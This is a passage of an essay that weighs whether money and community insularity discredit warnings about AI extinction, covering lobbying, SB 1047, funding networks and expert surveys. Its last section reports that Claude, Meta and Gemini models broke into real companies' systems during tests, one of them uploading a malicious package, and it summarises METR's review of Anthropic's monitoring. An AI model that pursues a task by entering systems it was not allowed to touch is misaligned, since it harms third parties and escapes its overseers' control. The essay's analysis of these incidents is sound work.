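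Swoboda and colleagues examined the charge as it applies to companies and governments. They broke it into four supposed effects of talk about extinction: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy discussions, companies steering debate towards the future, and politicians legislating for future risks. They think ChatGPT explains both the worry and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Executives are prominent in policy discussions, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played risks down. They also think frightening the public would be a risky strategy for a company, since frightened people tend to demand regulation now. They concede that some trade-offs are real, since cleaning biased training data, for instance, might do little to prevent extinction.

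Part of their case is out of date. They found limited evidence that companies steer discussion towards future risks, but by September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were loudly doing so. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion that November, in the largest public offering on record. A company can evidently warn of catastrophe and prosper, so it is more plausible than it seemed in 2025 that companies use such warnings as advertising. However, a company that believed its warnings might behave in the same way.

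The commercial motive also applies to only some of the people who warn about AI. Many academics and campaigners signed the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, they did not share the executives' interests. Some people warn at their own expense. The researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, reportedly two months before his shares vested, because he feared that the companies' systems would kill everyone. Ben Goertzel, who is trying to build AGI himself, replied in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had been a "doomer" long before he joined the industry and that an effective altruist network had helped orchestrate the publicity. He accepted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt. If Goertzel is right about Coxon's earlier views and the publicity, ideology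 explains the resignation better than greed does, and the charge that such warnings are advertising still doesn't apply.

### Regulation as a barrier to rivals

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain, said that large companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for the same purpose. Andreessen compared the campaign to the one for Prohibition, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported for profit. He thought the AI-risk campaign had both kinds of supporter, and that the ones seeking profit usually win.

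This charge is hard to reconcile with the one about advertising and distraction. Companies can't be talking about extinction both to keep regulators away and to bring them in, unless they want rules that constrain future systems, leave present products alone and burden small competitors more than themselves. A licensing requirement might do this, because a company with a large legal department can handle the paperwork. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses the firms of wanting roughly that, with restrictions on smaller rivals and more influence over the regulators.

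The people who made the charge in 2023 had commercial interests too. Meta gave its models away and stood to lose from limits on open release, Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and Ng runs a fund that builds them. If OpenAI's interests are a reason to discount Altman's warnings about danger, the same reasoning applies to these critics' claims about OpenAI.

Ng's later position is more careful. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn it against AI, and compares them to oil companies, which he says spread fear of nuclear power. The comparison also shows that a motive for spreading fear reveals little about whether the fear is justified. People had to count deaths to learn that nuclear power kills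 far fewer people than fossil fuels do, and could not have worked it out from the oil companies' interest in frightening them.

Proof of capture would not show that the danger is small, either. Manufacturers of fire sprinklers lobby for stricter building codes, but fires are still dangerous. Capture should affect confidence in a particular rule, and readers can look for it in the rule's text. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged a draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in 2026 to be stronger in some ways than the proposal it was based on and weaker in others. He did not find it clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Replacing many state laws with one federal law would suit an AI company very well, and a reader can see that in the draft without knowing whether anyone at Anthropic sincerely fears extinction.

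### The fellows in Congress

Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the dominant donor in effective altruism, and most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the foundation was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit the foundation had effectively created the year before. Three senators who led on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI.

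The foundation had close ties to two companies that licensing might have protected from competition. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, one of the foundation's officers sat on Anthropic's board, and the foundation's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench existing monopolies. Tim Stretton, who monitors Congress for a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest.

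The foundation answered that it had played no active role in choosing or placing the fellows. Horizon denied screening applicants for belief in long-term risks. In August 2022, however, the foundation had written that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophes, though it added that it did not expect any particular worldview. The foundation also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and so help smaller ones, but many of Politico's experts disputed this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic shares back into philanthropy.

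Politico's facts support a conclusion about how far to trust the advisers. An office without technical staff has to take much of what its adviser says on trust, so it ought to know who pays the adviser. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the congressional ethics office, asked for full disclosure, which would help whether or not the fellows were right about AI. Sage Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, compared the story with the nearly $69 million that five large technology companies had spent on federal lobbying in 2022. The foundation had set aside much less, nearly $3 million, for the first fellows, but an adviser who works in a senator's office may have more influence than a lobbyist who has to ask for a meeting.

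### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the two sides' accusations about money became part of the debate over a California bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year from 2026 and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

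Opponents said effective altruist money was behind the bill. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, and the centre had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells safety testing for AI systems, and critics accused him of using the bill to create customers for the company. In July 2024 Hendrycks announced that he would give up his stake, and he challenged venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same.

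Supporters of the bill replied that Andreessen's firm, the start-up incubator Y Combinator, Meta, Google and OpenAI all opposed it and had financial stakes in AI. When the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote against the bill, supporters pointed out that Andreessen's firm had invested in her company.

| Fact about money | Part of the bill it bore on | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
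| Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan | The yearly audits | Whether outside audits would find dangers that developers miss |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to the Center for AI Safety | No particular clause | Nothing in the text |
| Investors' stakes in start-ups | The $100 million threshold | How many start-ups spend that much on one model |
| Meta's interest in open models | Duties covering modified versions | Who answers for a model after its release |

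The investors complained loudest that the bill would crush start-ups. They had an obvious reason to say so, but the bill's $100 million threshold addressed most of the complaint, since very few start-ups were spending that much to train a model. The objection about open models was better. A company that publishes a model cannot control what other people do with it, and under the bill it could have remained responsible for some of the modified versions. Meta's objection was good even though Meta had a commercial reason to make it. Likewise, the audit clause deserved as much scrutiny after Hendrycks gave up his shares as it did before.

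The response to SB 1047 was also evidence against the capture theory. If the leading developers had been using fear of extinction to shut out competitors, they should have welcomed a bill about extreme dangers from the largest models, but OpenAI and Google opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building large models, supported the bill. A defender of the theory could say that the opponents wanted weaker rules from Congress, and OpenAI did say that it preferred federal rules. But if both support and opposition count as signs of capture, companies' responses to a bill cannot test the theory.

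Readers can weigh Newsom's stated reasons without knowing who lobbied him. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he worried about the burden on California's AI companies and thought the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive. The second reason conflicts with the investors' complaint, because a law that covered small models would have applied to many more start-ups.

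### Maps, newsrooms and elections

Sacks accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of paying for the fear of AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has mapped nearly $3 billion of funding for it. That total presumably covers several years and many kinds of grant. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending on long-term and existential risks at nearly $490 million, out of roughly $840 million in all. To find out how much money went into persuading the public, one would have to separate advertising and lobbying from the salaries of engineers who test models.

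Funding could shape what the public hears from journalists. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) describes a dispute that followed an NBC News story revealing that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter, a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. One of Tarbell's donors, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the story, and NBC added a disclosure. Coefficient Giving also funds Tarbell. Tarbell says it never directs coverage, and people at several of the host newsrooms told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows. A media ethics specialist whom Tani asked for a view had ties to one of the organisations and declined to give one.

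NBC was right to add the disclosure, but the complaint did not rebut the story, which depended on whether OpenAI had made the threats. Tarbell's money probably affects the choice of subject more than the accuracy of the reporting. A newsroom that gets a free AI reporter but has to pay for a housing reporter will tend to cover AI more closely, even if every article is accurate.

By October 2026 both sides were also spending on elections. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates of both parties. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by technology executives and investors, still held more than $31 million at the end of June. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had withdrawn a planned second donation of $25 million to it, partly because of a revolt inside the company. Jacob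 Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving because he feared Leading the Future would scare politicians into silence. This spending may help explain which candidates bring up the risk of extinction, but it is not evidence about how likely extinction is.

### Critics who accept the danger

Some of the harshest criticism of the advocates' money now comes from people who share their fear of AI. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, posting on LessWrong as So8res (2026), notes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that AI executives admit a sizable chance of destroying humanity, and asks whether it matters morally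 that they earn billions along the way. Hendrycks, whom the opponents of SB 1047 had accused of profiting from fear, heads the centre that organised a public statement against Anthropic's risk-taking on the day before the company's share sale. More than 1,000 people have signed the statement.

Part of the worry is about who will pay for oversight. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, and *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what happens when an AI company's staff become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* names Coefficient Giving as a possible recipient. That foundation already supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting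 on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant and that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies going public.

Jacobin also criticises the funding without disputing the danger. Effective altruists say they look for problems that are important, neglected and tractable. Jacobin argues that AI safety is not tractable, because nobody has a technical plan for making advanced AI safe, and not neglected, because Anthropic, a company valued at $1.5 trillion, says it is working on one. The second claim is weak, because money that goes to Anthropic mostly pays for building AI, and safety research could remain neglected. But this is a real argument about where grants should go, and someone who expects catastrophe could accept it.

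The financial interests in these cases do not all encourage alarm. A grant for research on extinction may encourage a researcher to find the risk large, but a donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares has a reason to criticise Anthropic less, and perhaps to think that a careful company can build dangerous systems safely. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile account of this wealth, says the expected share sales could release well over $100 billion for philanthropy. It also reports that more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement in July 2026 urging the White House to slow their companies down. Their warning deserves more weight than one from the expert paid to warn in the worked example if a slowdown would reduce the value of their shares, but less if it would protect their employers' lead over smaller rivals.

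## Arguments from the community that produces the claims

Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they reached their views separately. In the worked example, a warning from one independent expert raised a listener's confidence from 20% to 50%. A second would raise it to 80% and a third to 94%. But if the later experts are only repeating what the first one told them, the listener should stay at 50%, however many of them there are.

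Outsiders can't easily tell which of these is happening. After an Anthropic researcher warned of human extinction in September 2026, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of people irreversibly losing control of AI very soon. Christiano is a leading researcher in alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, he used to work at OpenAI, founded the organisation from which the AI evaluator METR grew, and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. These ties don't make him wrong, and he can judge the technical evidence better than most people. But he and the researcher probably learned much of the argument from the same sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement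 between two independent witnesses.

A community can produce this kind of repetition without anyone being dishonest. A foundation that takes extinction seriously pays for research into it. Most of the people who apply for the grants and training courses are already persuaded by the argument. They publish on forums where their colleagues vote on the posts, later writers cite those posts, and a reader who follows the references can end up back at the same few essays. In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, an effective altruist wrote that they were bothered by what looked like an information cascade in AI-risk circles, where people adopt a view because others hold it and newcomers then mistake all of them for people who reached it independently.

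### The Princeton study

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's centre for technology policy published a study of this community in *First Monday* in 2024. They examined how it forms its beliefs through web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Its recruitment and research reinforce each other, and its members carry its ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

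Ahmed described how this community works in an interview on the philosophy podcast Overthink (*Episode 101*). Her group began by looking at what the FTX Future Fund, a large donor, was funding. They found researchers posting work on forums without peer review and building on each other's posts very quickly because they thought time was short. The community also had its own philanthropies, think tanks, and polling organisations to measure how many people feared AI. Ahmed found most of her interviewees "very earnest", and some of them rejected the label of effective altruist. She also said that the people who want to stop AI development were not particularly well funded.

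The Princeton group argue that understanding this culture is crucial to evaluating the community's claims. That is true of its forecasts, which most readers have to take on trust, but much less true of arguments they can check. Ahmed told Overthink that the community uses think tanks and polls as other groups always have. People spreading a true belief would do the same, so the study cannot show that this belief is false. It does help explain why so many people adopted the belief so quickly, which matters to anyone who treats its popularity as evidence in the way Klement described. The worry is older than the community, as Turing's and Wiener's warnings show.

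### Insularity

Transformer's article describes a field in which researchers often share funders, offices and homes. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and the article discloses that it is also Transformer's main funder. Many researchers skip peer review because even the fastest conferences take about three months. They post instead on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. *From Paperclips to Bombs* reports that LessWrong moderators review every newcomer's first contribution. To join the Alignment Forum, even people who work on alignment professionally must first gain the trust of existing members. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual machine-learning venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked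 with them.

This has affected the quality of the research. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety keep rediscovering existing methods. Transformer also quotes a paper that compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues aims of its own, with the ape-language research of fifty years ago. The paper takes the danger seriously but warns that a small, tight-knit group who already expect rogue behaviour may be too ready to see it. This criticism is more damaging than a general complaint about cliques, because evidence of scheming bears directly on the extinction argument.

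Outside checks would help, but they seem to be rare. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None cited a replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim, although nine discussed the limits of their results. Navaie was the only rater, and with a sample this small, the true share of papers with outside checks could be as high as 28%.

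Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured insularity on a larger scale. They collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two such papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. A chain of five co-authorships could connect 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

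That gap is real but not enormous, and ethics researchers are almost as insular as safety researchers: 68.2% of their collaborations are with each other, against 73.5% for safety researchers. Anyone who discounts the warnings because safety researchers are insular has nearly as much reason to discount the ethicists who criticise them. Roytburg and Miller counted shared authorship, not citations, so they did not test whether safety researchers mainly cite each other. Safety research as a whole is also not the same as the community that the Princeton group studied. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers, and the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which has little to do with extinction.

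Forum users can also catch mistakes. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts gave a 23% probability to rapid AI progress by 2030. It had instead asked them what share of their panel would later say that progress had been rapid. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post about the panel, the institute corrected its report after users objected.

### Who stays to argue

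Nuño Sempere, a forecaster from inside the movement, made a sceptical argument in 2023 that would hold even if the forums were perfectly open. Someone who hears the case for AI doom and puts the chance at one in a million will not spend ten years refuting it. The people who keep working on the question are those who found the case convincing, and over the years they prepare an answer to every common objection. A newcomer would therefore find one side far better prepared than the other whether or not the risk was real.

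One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compared this with Christian apologetics, which has many more full-time writers than its opponents. Nobody has hidden the arguments against AI risk, but hardly anyone was ever paid to look for them. The same forecaster admitted that defenders of evolution also had many prepared replies to creationists, so a lopsided debate does not show that the better-prepared side is wrong.

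Sempere suspected social pressure too. He noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often became more worried about AI. He also felt pressure to dismiss a method that tends to give lower estimates, which breaks the risk into steps and multiplies their probabilities. He still put the probability of doom at about 10%, but he was arguing against people who put it at 80%. He conceded that he might be reacting to views from 2016 to 2019 that nobody still held.

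AI has advanced quickly since then, which weakens his doubts about timing but not his point about selection. Opponents of AI regulation now have plenty of money, but much of it has gone into elections, which does little to supply the missing counter-arguments.

### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was an effective altruist and one of the most generous funders of research on AI risk. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, his Future Fund collapsed with it, and organisations that had planned around his money suddenly lost it. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that leaders of effective altruism had heard warnings about his conduct years before the bankruptcy.

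The collapse of FTX is good evidence that effective altruism's leaders judged people badly and had let too much depend on one fortune. Both failings matter for AI wherever safety depends on trusting somebody. FTX had invested about $500 million in Anthropic, for example. Many effective altruists also trusted Bankman-Fried, which is a reason for caution about their assurances that a company's leaders are careful.

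Critics drew wider conclusions. A writer in The Point's *Dispatches from the present* gave Bankman-Fried's funding as one reason to distrust people who worry about AI, and the quality of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction as another. Torres blamed longtermism, because the huge numbers of future people it considers can seem to justify almost any present harm. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism and had advised the Future Fund, answered that the movement had long warned against such reasoning and that Bankman-Fried had not listened. Bankman-Fried made it harder to tell whether longtermism had motivated him when he told a *Vox* reporter that a lot of his talk about ethics had been a front. If Torres is right, longtermism is dangerous to act on, but Bankman-Fried's reasons for taking his customers' money don't affect how hard it will be to control a powerful AI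 system.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubted that the people around the Future Fund could foresee threats to humanity, because they had failed to foresee the threat to the fund itself. Professional investors missed the fraud too, but the community's failure to foresee it is still a fair reason to give its forecasts less weight. It does not show that the community exaggerates threats, because the community overlooked a real danger.

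### What people outside the community think

If the fear of extinction were only a product of this community, it should be rare among outsiders. Early surveys could not settle whether it was. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, but Müller and Bostrom chose the groups themselves and ran the survey from Bostrom's own institute at Oxford.

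AI Impacts, a research group with ties to the safety community, did better with its 2023 survey. According to its *FAQ*, the group wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published in any of six leading venues. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. AI Impacts offered payment to encourage replies, and 2,778 people, about 15%, took part. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5%, or 10% in one version of the question.

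Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* linked the survey to effective altruism's preoccupation with AI. AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers were probably keener to reply, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, which roughly caps safety researchers' share of the sample. Respondents who had thought about it little or very little also gave a median of 5%. This is a strong reply to the charge that believers produced the result, but it does not make 5% a good estimate, because someone who has hardly considered a question may write 5% just to mean "unlikely". AI Impacts treats the figures as rough guesses, useful mainly for showing that the worry is not confined to a few people.

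Forecasters with good records are more sceptical of AI risk than experts are. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, in which experts debated existential risks with superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Both groups' views changed little over months of debate.

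| Who answered | How they came to take part | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, 2023 | Invited as published authors | 5% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Recruited; 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Recruited for their records; 9% had been to one | 0.38% |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026 | Volunteered | About 3% |
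| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Chose to attend | About 50% |

The Metaculus figure, from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), is AI's share of a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100. Attendees gave the Harvard figure, from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), before the event began. Researchers had given a median answer of 5% to nearly the same question, so the tenfold difference probably largely reflects who chose to attend. The rows are only roughly comparable because some questions included permanent disempowerment and others covered only extinction.

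The experts may have given a higher figure in the tournament because they knew more about AI, rather than because of their ties to effective altruism. In one early test, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI did reach it, so both groups were much too cautious, the superforecasters more so. That is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' scepticism about the pace of AI, but it is little evidence about whether fast progress ends in extinction.

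The same ambiguity affects more recent work. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety. Advocates can say that these researchers would worry more if they knew the arguments, while sceptics can say that people inclined to believe the arguments are the ones who seek them out. Only an experiment that randomly assigned researchers to study the arguments on both sides could distinguish between these explanations.

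By November 2026 concern had clearly spread well beyond the community. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems, though they might want this for reasons other than extinction, such as misuse or lost jobs. The public's fears are even weaker evidence. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) notes that the poll it covers followed warnings from industry figures, so many respondents may have been repeating what they had just heard.

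### Break-ins during tests

Some evidence comes from recorded incidents rather than opinions. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

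Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). The evidence therefore doesn't come only from Anthropic, which a suspicious reader might think benefits when its models look formidable. Neither Meta nor Google grew out of effective altruism, and the companies whose systems the models entered can examine their own records. These incidents make it harder to maintain the criticism, which Ahmed passed on in 2024, that people who call for a halt to AI exaggerate what the systems can do.

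METR, the evaluator that grew out of Christiano's organisation, is a less independent source. In October 2026 it published a *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, which it would not have said if it were simply spreading alarm. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Readers can compare much of this with Anthropic's published report. However, METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring fell after it saw examples that the public version left out, so readers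 have to take its word for that part.

All of this is a long way from extinction. The break-ins support the premise that developers do not fully control what their systems do. They give little support to the premise that a system will gather resources and resist shutdown for the sake of its own goals, because by Anthropic's account the models were pursuing tasks that people had set them. Nor do they show that people could not stop a much more capable system. If METR is right that the risk is low mainly because the systems' abilities are limited, future risk depends heavily on whether methods of control improve before that limit disappears. Whether they will is still a matter of judgment, and readers who defer to specialists on it will often be relying on members of this community.
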